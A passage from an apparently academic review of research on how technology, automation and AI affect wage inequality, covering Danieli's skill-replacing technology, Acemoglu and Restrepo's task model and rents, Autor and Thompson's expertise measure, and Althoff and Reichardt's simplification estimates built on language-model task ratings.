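Routine workers were spread almost evenly across the bottom half of the wage distribution, so a fall in the value of routine work should have lowered wages across that whole half. Instead, the fall was concentrated around the median. (Goos and Manning's finding that routine work is most common in the middle third is compatible with this, because it is still common lower down.)

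The timing of wage changes also does not fit the routine-biased explanation. Middle wages stopped falling relative to low wages around 2000, and inequality in the bottom half of the wage distribution began to grow again, yet routine employment kept declining.

Finally, average pay in routine occupations fell only modestly, even though Bosquet and colleagues find that their share of American jobs fell from 42.9 percent in 1970 to 26.1 percent in 2017. Such a large drop in demand should have lowered pay more. Autor and Thompson explain this last puzzle by whether the tasks that disappeared were the expert ones, while Danieli explains all three puzzles by a change in what technology replaces.

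### Replacing skill within a job

Most models of routine bias assume that technology lowers every routine worker's pay by the same proportion. Danieli instead allows technology to change how much skill matters within a routine job. Let φ be a routine worker's output, θ the worker's skill and τ the level of technology. The crucial quantity is

ε = ∂² log φ / ∂θ ∂τ

The parameter ε measures how technological progress changes the return to skill, meaning the proportional gain in output from a little more skill. If ε is zero, technology is skill-neutral and all routine workers become more productive by the same percentage. If ε is positive, technology is skill-enhancing and productivity grows by a larger percentage for more skilled workers. If ε is negative, technology is skill-replacing and productivity grows by a larger percentage for less skilled workers. Danieli proves that the pay gap between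 any two people who stay in the routine occupation widens when ε is positive and narrows when it is negative.

Cashiers are Danieli's main example. They once had to do arithmetic, which some did much faster than others, but now the till does it. Suppose a quick cashier used to serve 30 customers an hour and a slow one 20, and that they now serve 40 and 36. The quick cashier's lead has shrunk from 50 percent to 11 percent. Suppose also that cheaper service lowers the pay per customer from 50 cents to 35. The quick cashier's hourly wage falls from $15 to $14, while the slow one's rises from $10 to $12.60. Average pay rises slightly, even though the more skilled worker earns less.

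The mechanism in this example explains both why average pay in routine occupations could hold up and why middle wages fell. The best-paid routine workers earned about the median wage, so a technology that mainly hurt them lowered middle wages. Many of them then left for abstract jobs, or younger people with similar skills never entered routine work. Eventually, routine occupations employed mostly low-skilled people, and further technological change lowered pay at the bottom instead. The same technology could therefore reduce inequality in the lower half of the wage distribution in the 1990s and increase it after 2000.

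### Danieli's evidence

To test this, Danieli used data for 1980 to 2017 from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, an American survey that interviews the same people repeatedly. Pay within an occupation can become more equal because the return to skill falls or because skilled workers leave, and following people over time helps to separate the two. Danieli estimated a fixed level of skill for each person from their wages, using years of schooling to correct for errors in those estimates. The return to that skill was allowed to differ by year and type of occupation.

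The return to skill in routine occupations halved between 1987 and 2017. If two people's skills would have earned them wages 50 log points apart in abstract jobs in 1980, their wages in routine jobs differed by about 30 log points in 1987 and about 15 in 2017. The return to skill fell much less in abstract jobs and hardly changed in manual jobs. The average skill of routine workers also declined, from about the workforce average in the early 1980s to below that of manual workers by 2015. Most of this decline came from new entrants. In the early 1980s, nearly half of middle-skilled people starting work took routine jobs, compared with about a third after 2010.

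Danieli then measured how much of the polarization of wages this process could explain. The measure was the skewness of log wages, which rises when wages at both ends grow relative to the middle. It has three parts:

skewness = average skewness within occupations + skewness of occupations' average wages + 3 × covariance between an occupation's average wage and the variance of its wages

The last part is large when wages vary widely within well-paid occupations but not within badly paid ones. Skewness doubled from 0.095 in 1992 to 0.190 in 2002, and this part accounts for 78 percent of the increase. Changes in average wages between occupations, which would reflect a uniform loss for routine workers, account for only 15 percent. Together, the two make up the 93 percent of wage trends that Danieli attributes to skill-replacing technology.

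The 78 percent figure overstates how much Danieli's theory explains, because it includes everything related to occupations, even the 15 percent that the older theory would also predict. About half of the 78 percent comes from growing inequality within well-paid occupations, which Danieli's theory explains only indirectly, through less skilled people moving into abstract jobs. The calculation also only divides up a trend and doesn't directly measure which employers adopted new machines.

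Danieli acknowledges that the paper does not establish cause and effect, but argues that rival explanations fit less well. If changes in the minimum wage, unions or trade were responsible, the results should be stronger when workers are grouped by industry or education, but they are much stronger by occupation. This argument is persuasive for unions and trade but less so for the minimum wage, because Danieli drops the lowest 5 percent of wages, which removes many of the people the minimum wage affects most. Gaggl and Wright's study of a British tax incentive for computing provides better causal evidence. It found that new technology narrowed pay gaps among routine workers within firms.

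The results of Bosquet and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory. In places that lost more routine jobs, people who had never been to college lost slightly more than people with some college, whereas skill-replacing technology should mainly hurt the more skilled. But their estimates cover workers in all occupations, so crowding in low-paid jobs could hide narrowing pay gaps within routine jobs. The cashier example is also awkward, because American statistics count cashiers as sales workers and Danieli's main classification puts sales among manual jobs, although Danieli reports that moving sales to the routine group makes little difference.

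### Machines that learn without written rules

The theory of routine-biased technological change assumes that a machine can do a task only after someone has written down the task's rules. Autor named the resulting limit on automation Polanyi's paradox, after the philosopher's remark that we know more than we can tell. Engineers can simplify the surroundings until a few rules are enough, as on an assembly line where every windshield arrives in the same position, but someone still has to write those rules. The assumption doesn't hold for machines that learn from examples, because they can do a task without anyone writing down its rules.

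In 2003, Autor and colleagues mentioned neural networks, the kind of learning system behind today's language models, only in a footnote. They judged that such software had so far played little part in the computer revolution, and described the need for explicit instructions as a constraint "at present". By 2014, Autor was describing machines that learn from human examples as computer science's way around Polanyi's paradox, but he still considered the obstacles immense. Language models have since overcome many of them. The 2003 paper listed legal writing, medical diagnosis and persuasion among the tasks in which computers would help people without replacing them, and AI can now do versions of all three.

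Whether the theory still holds depends on what "routine" means. Autor and colleagues called a task routine only if people could write down all its steps, and much of what AI does falls outside that definition. Under this narrow definition, the theory is still a good account of the decades when software needed explicit rules, and it still applies to payroll programs. But it predicted that computers would help lawyers write because a machine could find cases and could not draft an argument. Now that machines can draft arguments, the theory gives no basis for predicting whether lawyers will gain or lose.

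Some writers preserve the theory by broadening the meaning of "routine." Tyson and Zysman's description of AI as routine-biased change "on steroids" tends in this direction. In the late 1990s, language programs could not handle idioms or bad grammar, so interpreting an ordinary conversation was clearly non-routine. Language models now handle both, but conversation is no simpler than it was, and still nobody has written down complete rules for understanding it. Calling the task routine today can only mean that machines can now do it. If so, "technology replaces routine tasks" is true by definition, and no evidence could count against it. Card and DiNardo made the same complaint about skill bias.

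The usual data make it easy to stretch the meaning of "routine". Danieli and Bosquet et al. both classify whole groups of occupations as routine, such as office and production work, without checking which tasks a programmer could specify. If AI reduces office employment, the lost jobs would count as routine whether or not the machines had followed written rules.

A looser definition could still be useful if researchers fixed it before seeing which jobs lost out. For example, they might define routine work as repetitive work and test whether AI replaces people in repetitive jobs sooner than in varied ones. For older software, they have an independent measure because they can compare job descriptions with the text of patents. But a theory about repetition would need to explain why repetitive work is easier for AI, because the old explanation, that people can write down the rules for the work,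 no longer applies.

Under Danieli's condition on the return to skill, a technology that takes over some of a worker's tasks is skill-replacing if those tasks require more skill than the average task in the job. The condition does not depend on the premise about written rules, because it applies however the machine learned to do the tasks. Danieli suggests that AI could therefore narrow pay gaps within non-routine occupations, as earlier machines did within routine ones. Suppose experienced paralegals draft contracts much better than new ones, but both are equally good at filing documents with the court. If AI takes over the drafting, the experienced paralegals lose most of their advantage. If it takes over the filing, everyone has more time for drafting, and the pay gap between experienced and new paralegals widens.

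## How automation and new tasks move wages

Danieli's condition concerns pay gaps between people in the same occupation. To predict the pay gap between graduates and everyone else, economists need to know whose tasks machines take over. Most now use a model built by Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, which keeps the race between schooling and technology and adds a term for who does which task.

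### Dividing up the tasks

In the model, firms make a single product by completing many tasks. Skilled workers, unskilled workers and capital differ in how productive they are at each task, and firms assign each task to whichever can do it at the lowest cost. If a graduate earns 1.76 times as much as a non-graduate, a firm gives the graduate a task only if the graduate does it more than 1.76 times as fast and no machine can do it for less. The model assumes that firms can assign tasks one by one, although real jobs bundle them together.

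In "Unpacking Skill Bias", Acemoglu and Restrepo derive this equation for the skill premium:

d ln(wH/wL) = −(1/σ) d ln(H/L) + ((σ−1)/σ) d ln(AH/AL) + (1/λ) d ln(ΓH/ΓL)

The first two terms come from the canonical model and represent schooling and productivity. In the third, ΓH and ΓL are the shares of tasks that skilled and unskilled workers do, and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. This term captures changes in which workers do which tasks, holding their supply and productivity fixed.

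Automation works through the third term. When machines take over some unskilled tasks, unskilled workers have to crowd into the tasks that remain, and their relative pay falls. The paper's Proposition 1 gives the size of the effect:

d ln(wH/wL) = (1/σ) × (share of unskilled workers' tasks that machines take over)

The share weights each task by the working hours it used to take. With σ at 1.4, a loss of 10 percent of unskilled workers' tasks raises the skill premium by 10/1.4, or about 7 log points, which would move the American ratio from 1.76 to about 1.89. If machines take 10 percent of skilled workers' tasks, the premium falls by about 7 log points, to about 1.64. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention this second case only in a footnote, where they suggest that AI may be an example and note that the spinning and weaving machines of the industrial revolution replaced skilled artisans.

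In the canonical model, σ determines whether graduates' relative pay rises or falls when they become more productive. In the task model, the direction depends on who loses tasks, and σ affects only the size of the change. The same 10 percent loss moves the premium by 20 log points if σ is 0.5, but by only 5 if σ is 2. The effect shrinks because workers who lose tasks become cheaper to hire, so firms give them some of the other group's tasks. These shifts, which Acemoglu and Restrepo call ripple effects, reduce the first group's loss by passing part of it to the second.

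### Large pay changes from small productivity gains

The canonical model can explain the rise in the college premium only with implausibly fast productivity growth. The task model can explain it with much less, because the premium depends on how many tasks machines take over, while productivity depends on how much money this saves.

Suppose unskilled workers earn 40 percent of national income and lose a tenth of their tasks to machines that do the work 30 percent more cheaply, which is roughly what industrial robots save. Total productivity rises by 0.4 × 0.1 × 30, or 1.2 percent. If the machines are only 5 percent cheaper than the workers, productivity rises by 0.2 percent. The skill premium rises by 7 log points in both cases. In the canonical model, where the premium rises because graduates become more productive, the same increase would require total productivity to rise by about 6 percent.

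Small savings are bad for the workers whom machines replace, because there is little extra output to create demand for their remaining tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, give a formula for a group's wage w that shows this most simply when there are no ripple effects:

d ln w = (1/λ) × (d ln y − δ)

Here y is the economy's output and δ is the share of the group's tasks that machines take over. A group that loses 10 percent of its tasks therefore earns lower wages unless output grows by more than 10 percent. Ripple effects reduce the loss, but the model can easily explain why real wages fell for less educated American men, which was hard to explain with the canonical model.

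Acemoglu and Restrepo calculate that automation with cost savings of 30 percent could explain the rise in the college premium between 1963 and 1987 with productivity growth of only 0.54 percent a year. Actual growth was 1.2 percent, so the explanation no longer requires more growth than occurred. But it does require a great deal of automation. Katz and Murphy's trend raised the premium by 3.3 log points a year. Multiplying that by their σ of 1.41 implies that unskilled workers would have lost 4.7 percent of their tasks every year, or about two-thirds of their 1963 tasks over 24 years. It seems more likely that some of the trend came from other changes, including new work for graduates.

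### New tasks

Technology also creates new tasks. Acemoglu and Restrepo point out that all programming occupations, and most manufacturing engineering and back-office work, are new since the first half of the twentieth century. New tasks raise demand for whoever can do them most cheaply. If graduates gain new tasks equal to 10 percent of the work they already do, the skill premium rises by 7 log points at σ = 1.4. It falls by the same amount if non-graduates gain new tasks on that scale instead.

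New tasks can therefore cancel the effect of automation or double it. If non-graduates lose a tenth of their tasks to robots and gain as many new ones, the premium doesn't change. If the new tasks go to graduates instead, the premium rises by 14 log points. AI's effect on the premium would likewise depend on who does the work it creates. Automating graduates' tasks might not lower the premium at all if the jobs of building, checking and managing AI systems go mainly to graduates.

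Other kinds of technology don't reassign tasks. A better drill for a machine that already drills doesn't take work from anyone, and a tool that speeds up workers at their existing tasks doesn't change the division of tasks at first. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, stress that these technologies have different effects on wages and on workers' share of income, so measuring technology as a single quantity can mislead.

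### Evidence from American industries

To test the model, Acemoglu and Restrepo compared 44 American industries over two periods, 1947 to 1987 and 1987 to 2016. They had no direct record of which tasks machines took over, so they inferred it from labour's share of each industry's value added. When that share fell over five years by more than changes in wages and the price of capital could explain, they counted the fall as displacement, meaning automation. They counted unexplained rises as reinstatement, meaning new tasks. They measured relative demand for skill as the total pay of an industry's college workers relative to that of its high school workers.

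From 1987 to 2016, an industry with 10 percent more displacement had an 8 percent larger increase in relative demand for college workers. Displacement explained about 30 percent of the variation between industries. New tasks once narrowed the gap between graduates and non-graduates, but more recently they have widened it. Before 1987, industries with more reinstatement had smaller increases in demand for college workers, presumably because non-graduates got much of the new work. After 1987, 10 percent more reinstatement went with 7 percent more demand for college workers.

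These results support the model's predictions about direction but leave most of the growth in demand for graduates unexplained. Displacement across the whole economy ran at 0.55 percent a year after 1987. By the authors' calculation, this could raise relative demand for graduates by up to 0.44 percent a year, less than a fifth of the total increase of 2.4 percent. The displacement measure is also indirect. If firms in an industry merge and raise their prices, labour's share falls and the industry looks more automated than it is.

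In a 2022 article in *Econometrica*, Acemoglu and Restrepo concluded that between 50 and 70 percent of the changes in the US wage structure since 1980 came from falling relative wages among groups that did routine work in rapidly automating industries. They divided American workers into 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age, sex and ethnicity, and estimated how much each group had lost to automation based on the industries it worked in and the amount of routine work it did there.

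The estimates of a fifth and more than half differ partly because the two studies explain different things. The industry calculation concerns demand for college workers as a whole, while the 2022 study explains wage differences among hundreds of groups, including differences between people with the same education. Among workers without a degree, for example, a man who worked in a car factory in 1980 lost much more than a woman who worked in a hospital. But the 2022 estimate still relies on labour's share to detect automation, and adds the usual assumption about which occupations are routine.

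In an interview that Robohub republished, Acemoglu called the findings "controversial" because they give automation a much bigger role, and other causes a smaller one, than other economists had. He also said that the findings don't rule out explanations unrelated to technology, and that workers' bargaining power often affects how fast firms automate.

### Automation of jobs that pay above the market rate

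Acemoglu and Restrepo later studied bargaining power more closely. Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licensing rule, or an employer's wish to discourage shirking. Economists call the excess a rent. It doesn't include extra pay for scarce skills or for dangerous work.

A firm saves more by automating a job that pays a rent, meaning a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere. Suppose two equally able workers earn $20 an hour in a warehouse and $27 in a unionized car plant, and a machine could do either job for $25 an hour. The warehouse keeps its worker, while the car plant buys the machine and saves $2 an hour. The car worker then takes a warehouse job and produces $20 worth of output an hour. The machine costs $25 an hour and frees up labour worth only $20, so the economy loses $5 an hour even though the car plant's profits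 rise.

When automation takes over some of a group's tasks, all its members can earn less, and some also lose a rent, which is pay above what they could earn elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the jobs American workers lost to automation paid about 35 percent more than those workers' alternatives. A group that lost a tenth of its tasks would therefore lose an extra 3.5 percent of its average pay. Ripple effects don't reduce this extra loss. A lower market wage makes a group cheaper to hire, which helps it win other tasks, but losing a rent doesn't have this effect.

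They estimate that automation accounts for 52 percent of the growth in US wage inequality between demographic groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for the affected groups' work accounts for 42 percentage points of this, and lost rents for the other 10. Lost rents are therefore about a fifth of automation's contribution, although MIT's news article on the paper, Dizikes (2026), in *Study*, attributes about a fifth of all growth in income inequality to them. The savings from automation raised total productivity by about 3 percent over those 36 years, but moving people out of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 percent of that gain, leaving 0.3 to 1.3 percent.

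The model also predicts that automation makes pay more equal within the groups it hurts. The lowest-paid members earn no rent, so they lose only through the fall in the group's market wage. Better-paid members lose more because firms target their jobs for automation. Losses may be smaller at the very top because machines can't do some of the best-paid work. In American data, the losses were largest between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay within each group. This may help explain why inequality among non-graduates has levelled off and then declined since the 1990s, while inequality among graduates has kept growing.

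Danieli explains a similar narrowing without rents, arguing that machines reduced the value of skill. The two explanations differ over whether high pay in these jobs reflected skill or luck. Acemoglu and Restrepo use several signs of rents, including how much pay workers lose after losing a job and how rarely they quit. Low quit rates are helpful evidence because a worker with valuable general skills could move to another employer for similar pay. But a worker whose skills are useful to only one employer also rarely quits and loses a lot when laid off, so the evidence doesn't fully separate rents from skill. The productivity estimate depends heavily on whether the lost pay was a rent, because only then is the loss a waste in the sense of the car plant example.

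### Machines that take graduates' tasks

In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) model what happens when machines compete with graduates as well as non-graduates. Their examples of occupations at risk include accounting, radiology and paralegal work. They order tasks by complexity and assume that graduates' advantage over non-graduates grows with complexity. Machines can do the simplest tasks and a separate range of complex ones, while people do the tasks between those ranges and the most complex tasks of all. In most earlier models, machines did a single continuous range of tasks, which made it hard to study competition with both groups at once.

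Low-skill automation extends the range of simple tasks that machines can do and always raises the skill premium, while high-skill automation extends the range of complex tasks they can do and always lowers it. Non-graduates don't necessarily earn more when the premium falls. When graduates and non-graduates compete for some of the same tasks, the effect of high-skill automation on real wages depends on how much capital the economy has, as the table shows.

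| Supply of capital | Graduates' wages | Non-graduates' wages |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce | Fall | Fall |
| Moderate | Fall | Rise |
| Abundant | Rise | Rise |

When capital is scarce, machines are expensive to use, so replacing graduates with them saves little and creates little extra demand for anyone's work. The displaced graduates also look for simpler tasks. A junior lawyer whose legal research now goes to a machine may take on a paralegal's tasks, and the paralegal may end up with less work or lower pay. Graduates still lose more than non-graduates, so inequality between the two groups falls, although all workers are worse off. In the extreme case where the two groups are almost equally good at the tasks they compete for, the loss spreads so evenly that the graduate wage premium barely changes.

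Acemoglu and Restrepo cite evidence from before the current generation of AI that graduates move down in this way. Paul Beaudry, David Green and Benjamin Sand found that demand for cognitive skills in the United States weakened after 2000 and that highly skilled workers moved into less demanding jobs, pushing out less skilled workers. Their finding makes ripple effects plausible, but it doesn't show that automation started them.

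Non-graduates fare better in the long run. High-skill automation raises the return on capital, so investors build more machines until the return falls back to its usual level. The additional capital raises output enough that total wages rise, and non-graduates always gain. Graduates may still lose, because they alone bear the direct loss of tasks while everyone shares the benefits of higher output. Acemoglu and Restrepo warn that taxing capital in response to automation could therefore backfire by stopping this investment. To reach this conclusion, they assume that capital keeps growing until its return is back where it started, but they don't say how many years that takes.

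Automating complex tasks reduces the graduate wage premium only if graduates were doing those tasks. If graduates are scarce, non-graduates also do many complex tasks, and machines that take over those tasks widen the wage gap. To predict whether AI will reduce inequality, economists therefore need to know who does difficult work now, as well as whether AI can do it.

Bloom and colleagues reach a similar result without listing tasks. In their model, AI replaces high-skill workers directly, but it also makes the output of high-skill work cheaper, so firms use more of it in place of low-skill work. The skill premium falls only if the first effect is stronger, which depends on how easily AI can replace high-skill workers compared with how easily low-skill workers can.

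To illustrate this, they ran a simulation in which the skill premium falls from 2.00 to 1.70 when the stock of AI is worth half as much as the stock of industrial robots, to 1.62 when the two are equal, and to 1.52 when AI is worth twice as much. They took the numbers of workers and the value of other capital from American statistics, but they had no estimate of how easily AI replaces high-skill workers. They assumed an elasticity of substitution of 2 between AI and high-skill workers, compared with 1.5 between low-skill and high-skill workers and 4 between low-skill workers and robots. The premium had to fall because the 2 they assumed is higher than 1.5. Economists' usual estimates of the elasticity between graduates and non-graduates go as high as 2.5, and at that value the same AI would raise the premium.

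The size of the simulated fall means even less than its direction. Doubling the value of the robots brings it to only about $35 billion, or one two-thousandth of the $69 trillion of ordinary capital in the model, yet lowers graduates' relative pay by 24 percent. Bloom and colleagues also assumed the weights on each input, and those weights depend on the units of measurement. The published figures come from counting individual workers and single dollars. With the same weights but workers counted in millions and dollars in billions, the starting premium is about 0.73 and the largest fall is only about 1 percent. The simulation is not a forecast, but the paper does establish a condition that researchers can test.

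Bloom and colleagues add that robots are likely to spread at the same time as AI, which would offset some of the fall in the skill premium by reducing demand for low-skill workers. The same offset can occur in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. If machines take 10 percent of graduates' tasks and 10 percent of non-graduates' tasks, the skill premium does not change, and a researcher who looked only at the premium might miss the automation.

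### Labour's share of income

The canonical model includes only two kinds of worker, so it can't describe a large shift of income from workers to the owners of machines. In the task model, automation moves tasks from workers to capital, and the owners of capital receive the income from those tasks. In *The Race between Man and Machine*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) found that, with a fixed amount of capital, automation lowers both employment and labour's share of income, while new tasks for people raise both.

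The gap between workers can therefore narrow while the gap between workers and owners widens. Suppose an economy with equal numbers of graduates and non-graduates produces $100. Graduates receive $35, non-graduates $25 and owners of capital $40. AI then takes over some of the graduates' tasks and output grows to $110, of which graduates receive $33, non-graduates $28 and owners $49. The skill premium falls from 1.40 to 1.18, and total wages rise slightly, from $60 to $61. But labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 55 percent, and owners receive $9 of the additional $10.

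Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls, if total income grows enough. Kausik (2026) estimates that labour's share is above the level that would maximize wages in the United States and eleven other industrialized countries, so further automation should raise pay. By the same estimate, the falling labour share accounted for 16 percent of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. These estimates concern the general level of wages, and particular groups could still lose.

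Economists disagree about how much automation contributed to the past fall in labour's share of income. Matthew Rognlie found in 2015 that much of the measured rise in capital's share came from housing and from firms raising prices further above their costs, rather than from productive machinery. Rising house rents in San Francisco, for example, increase capital's share even if no machine takes over a task. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), which models automation's effects on income and wealth, treats Rognlie's finding as a limit on what a realistic model can assume.

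When automation raises the return on capital, people gain in proportion to what they own. In a model by Benjamin Moll, Lukasz Rachel and Restrepo, higher returns make existing fortunes grow faster, which concentrates wealth at the top. The college premium and the 90:10 ratio compare only wages, so neither would capture this. A graduate with a large share portfolio could lose salary to AI and still gain overall, while a non-graduate with no savings would be affected only through wages.

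## When technology changes how much expertise a job requires

The task model predicts that workers who lose tasks to machines will usually lose pay relative to everyone else. American accounting clerks don't fit this pattern. Between 1980 and 2018, computers took over much of their work, including recording transactions and reconciling bank statements, yet their average hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. Stock and inventory clerks lost similar tasks, such as computing prices and compiling inventories, and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, attribute the difference to the tasks that computers left for people.

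Computers made accounting clerk jobs harder to qualify for, because the work that remained was solving problems and making decisions that required specialized knowledge. Inventory clerk jobs became easier to qualify for, because those clerks were left with counting, stocking and weighing goods, which most adults can do with little training.

### Expertise as a barrier to entry

Expertise is the ability to do specific tasks that not everyone can do. It makes workers productive at those tasks and protects their pay by keeping out people who lack it. Autor and Thompson assume that expertise runs along a single scale, so workers can do any task at or below their own level but none above it. For example, an accountant can do a shelf-stacker's job, but not the reverse.

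Unlike Acemoglu and Restrepo, they also assume that each job is a bundle of tasks, and that the worker must do every task in it that machines don't. Bundling is realistic because some tasks are hard to hand over. For example, professionals who travel for work usually file their own expense claims, since only they know what each expense was for.

If machines take over a job's easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones. Fewer people qualify, so pay rises and employment falls. If machines take over the hard tasks instead, more people can do the remaining work, so pay falls and employment rises. These predicted changes in pay and employment are relative to other occupations.

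The same technology can first raise and later lower pay in one occupation. Suppose expertise runs from 0 to 1, and an occupation needs workers with at least 0.6. Machines can do all expert tasks up to some level, which rises as technology improves. While that level goes from 0.2 to 0.5, machines do more of the occupation's easier work, its workers become more productive, and their pay rises. When the level reaches 0.6, machines can do the occupation's last task that required expertise. People from other jobs can now move in, and pay drops at once to that of unskilled work. In this model, pay rises until just before it drops, so a long run of rising pay doesn't show that an occupation is safe.

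### The two kinds of clerk

Employment and pay moved in opposite directions in both jobs. The number of accounting clerks fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million between 1980 and 2018, while the number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 0.54 million to 1.48 million. In 1980 the inventory clerks earned 9 percent more than the accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned 32 percent less. This reversal is hard to explain by skill bias because, if higher pay indicates more skill, the inventory clerks were the more skilled group in 1980, yet their relative pay fell.

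The accounting clerks' gain is smaller relative to the general rise in pay. Average log wages for all workers rose by about 6 log points a decade, or roughly 23 over the period. Accounting clerks gained 33 log points, only about 10 more than the average. Inventory clerks fell behind the average by about 37.

Autor and Thompson acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because each clerk now gets more done and firms don't want much more bookkeeping. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity of substitution above 1 between the outputs of different occupations. Under this assumption, when bookkeeping gets cheaper, customers buy so much more of it that their total spending on it rises.

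Saturated demand probably explains part of the decline in accounting jobs. In the formal model, employment in an occupation that still requires expertise stays constant and falls only relative to occupations that have lost their entry barrier. The model therefore can't account for the loss of half a million accounting jobs while the American workforce grew. But demand alone doesn't easily explain why inventory clerks' pay fell as their numbers grew. If employers had simply wanted more clerks, pay should have risen too. The fall in pay suggests that more people had become able to do the job, or had fewer good alternatives to it.

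### Measuring expertise by vocabulary

Autor and Thompson measured how required expertise changed in 303 American occupations by analyzing the vocabulary of official job descriptions. Specialists invent words for things that they discuss often and outsiders seldom do, so a rare word that nearly always appears in one field, such as "elasticity", probably indicates expertise. "Pernicious" is also rare, but it counts as less expert because it appears in law, medicine, journalism and literature. Autor and Thompson scored words using a guide to how often 140,000 English words occur in school and college texts, and in which subjects. A task's expertise is the average score of the words in its description, and an occupation's expertise is the average across its tasks.

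The method makes some obvious mistakes. "Mop" seldom appears in textbooks, so it was scored as an expert word until Autor and Thompson corrected the scores with a list of words that nine- and ten-year-olds know. Dental assistants still score well above computer scientists. Managers in jobs with higher expertise scores earn slightly less than other managers, because descriptions of executive work use vague phrases such as "prepare plans". Across all occupations, though, those scoring one standard deviation higher paid 16 log points more on average in 1980 and 31 more in 2018. The relationship is weaker but still clear among occupations with similarly educated workers.

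To find out which tasks had changed, they compared the government's 1977 and 2018 job descriptions. The wording almost always differs between the two years, so they used software that turns each description into a list of numbers, with similar lists for descriptions that mean similar things. They counted a 1977 task with no close match in 2018 as removed, and a 2018 task with no close match in 1977 as added. File clerks, for example, stopped punching data onto cards and started entering it into computers. That is arguably the same task with a new machine, so the method may overstate how much some jobs changed.

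### What happened in 303 occupations

Pay and employment moved as the theory predicts. When an occupation's required expertise rose by a tenth of a standard deviation, its pay rose by almost 2 log points relative to other occupations and its employment fell by about 5, as if the supply of workers had fallen. When an occupation gained 10 percent more tasks, its pay rose by about 3 log points and its employment by 14, as if demand for its workers had increased.

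These patterns are statistically clear, but changes in expertise by themselves account for under 4 percent of the differences in wage growth between occupations and about 2 percent of the differences in employment growth. The data also can't show whether an occupation's pay rises because its existing workers earn more or because better-qualified people have replaced them.

Autor and Thompson then asked why pay in routine jobs held up while the number of those jobs shrank. For each occupation, they calculated how average expertise would change if every routine task it had in 1977 disappeared. Over the next four decades, pay fell in occupations where the routine tasks had been among the harder ones and rose where they had been among the easier ones. This is better evidence than a comparison of changes in expertise and pay over the same years, because the 1977 job descriptions can't reflect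 later changes in wages. The result also offers an alternative to Danieli's explanation, because gains in some routine jobs offset losses in others.

The employment half of this test depends heavily on which occupations are included. With almost all of them included, the estimated effect is close to zero. It becomes large and negative, as predicted, only when Autor and Thompson drop four occupations that nearly vanished, among them telephone operators and textile machine operators. They point out these cases contradict the model, which assumes that every job keeps some tasks machines can't do. They also had to leave out typists, mail carriers and bank tellers, because all of those workers' tasks were routine and removing the routine tasks left nothing to measure. The theory may therefore be least reliable for the jobs that automation affects most.

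### Tasks that become easier

In Autor and Thompson's theory, a job's expertise requirements change when it gains or loses tasks. AI can also make a task easier for the person who still does it. A new paralegal who couldn't draft a contract alone may manage it with help from a language model. Althoff and Reichardt (2026) call this "simplification" in *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* and estimate its effects alongside those of automation and augmentation.

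In their model, a worker's output y on a task is

y = ℓ × γ × f(h, r)

Here ℓ is the time the worker spends on the task, γ is how productive people in general are at it, h is the worker's skill and r is the skill that the task requires. Augmentation raises γ, which makes everyone more productive by the same percentage. Simplification lowers r. The function f rises with skill in every task, and it also includes a penalty for workers who fall short of the requirement. When h is below r, output is multiplied by

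exp(−0.044 × (r − h)²)

Skills and requirements run from 1 to 7. Suppose drafting contracts requires a verbal skill of 5. A paralegal with a skill of 3 produces 84 percent of what they would without the penalty for falling short. If AI lowers the requirement to 4, this rises to 96 percent, and the paralegal becomes 14 percent more productive. A colleague with a skill of 5 already met the requirement and gains nothing. In this model, simplifying a task can only narrow the gap between workers who do it. Althoff and Reichardt describe simplification as technological change biased towards low-skill workers, so the concept of skill bias still applies, but in the opposite direction.

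The estimates of how skill affects pay use data from an American survey that has followed a group of people since 1979 and recorded their wages, occupations and aptitude-test scores. The model includes manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal skills. In it, people choose occupations partly for the pay and partly for what they will learn, and they learn by doing tasks somewhat above their current level. Simplifying tasks therefore reduces how much workers learn.

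The main results assume moderate AI progress, in which AI saves a quarter of the time the average task takes and can do 22 percent of tasks by itself. The most common change in a skill requirement is a fall of one point. Once the economy has fully adjusted, the 90:10 ratio is 24 percent lower than it would be without AI, and average wages are 28 percent higher. The lowest-paid workers gain most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing. The ratio falls by 13 percent with slower progress and by 33 percent with faster progress.

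Simplification causes all of the fall in inequality, which would rise slightly without it. But it also lowers average wages by about 3 percent because people learn less. Augmentation accounts for most of the growth in average wages, and automation accounts for the rest.

These figures apply only if everyone uses AI. In American surveys from 2024, workers with less education used it less than better-educated people in the same occupation. Althoff and Reichardt infer that adopting AI costs 28 percent of a worker's output for the slowest learners and 22 percent for the fastest. With these costs included, the 90:10 wage ratio still falls by 15 percent, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent, so some workers must end up earning less. These cost estimates may be too high, because they reflect a time when few firms had experience with AI and the calculation does not allow for any later fall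 in costs.

### Estimates of AI that come from AI

The survey data show how skills affected pay before AI, while the estimates of how AI changes each task come from language models. Althoff and Reichardt gave several models descriptions of 19,530 tasks and asked how much time AI would save, whether AI could do the task alone, and which skills the task would require before and after workers had AI. The wage results above use the ratings of one model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 from 2024. These ratings are partly forecasts, because the moderate scenario describes capabilities that AI is still expected to reach.

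The size of the fall in inequality depends directly on these ratings. In the equation, a lower expertise requirement always helps less skilled workers most, so once a language model has rated most tasks as easier with AI, the economic model will necessarily show that simplification reduces inequality to some degree. The language model might well produce such ratings by default. The ratings fall by exactly one point suspiciously often, even for tasks as different as those of a surgeon and a filing clerk.

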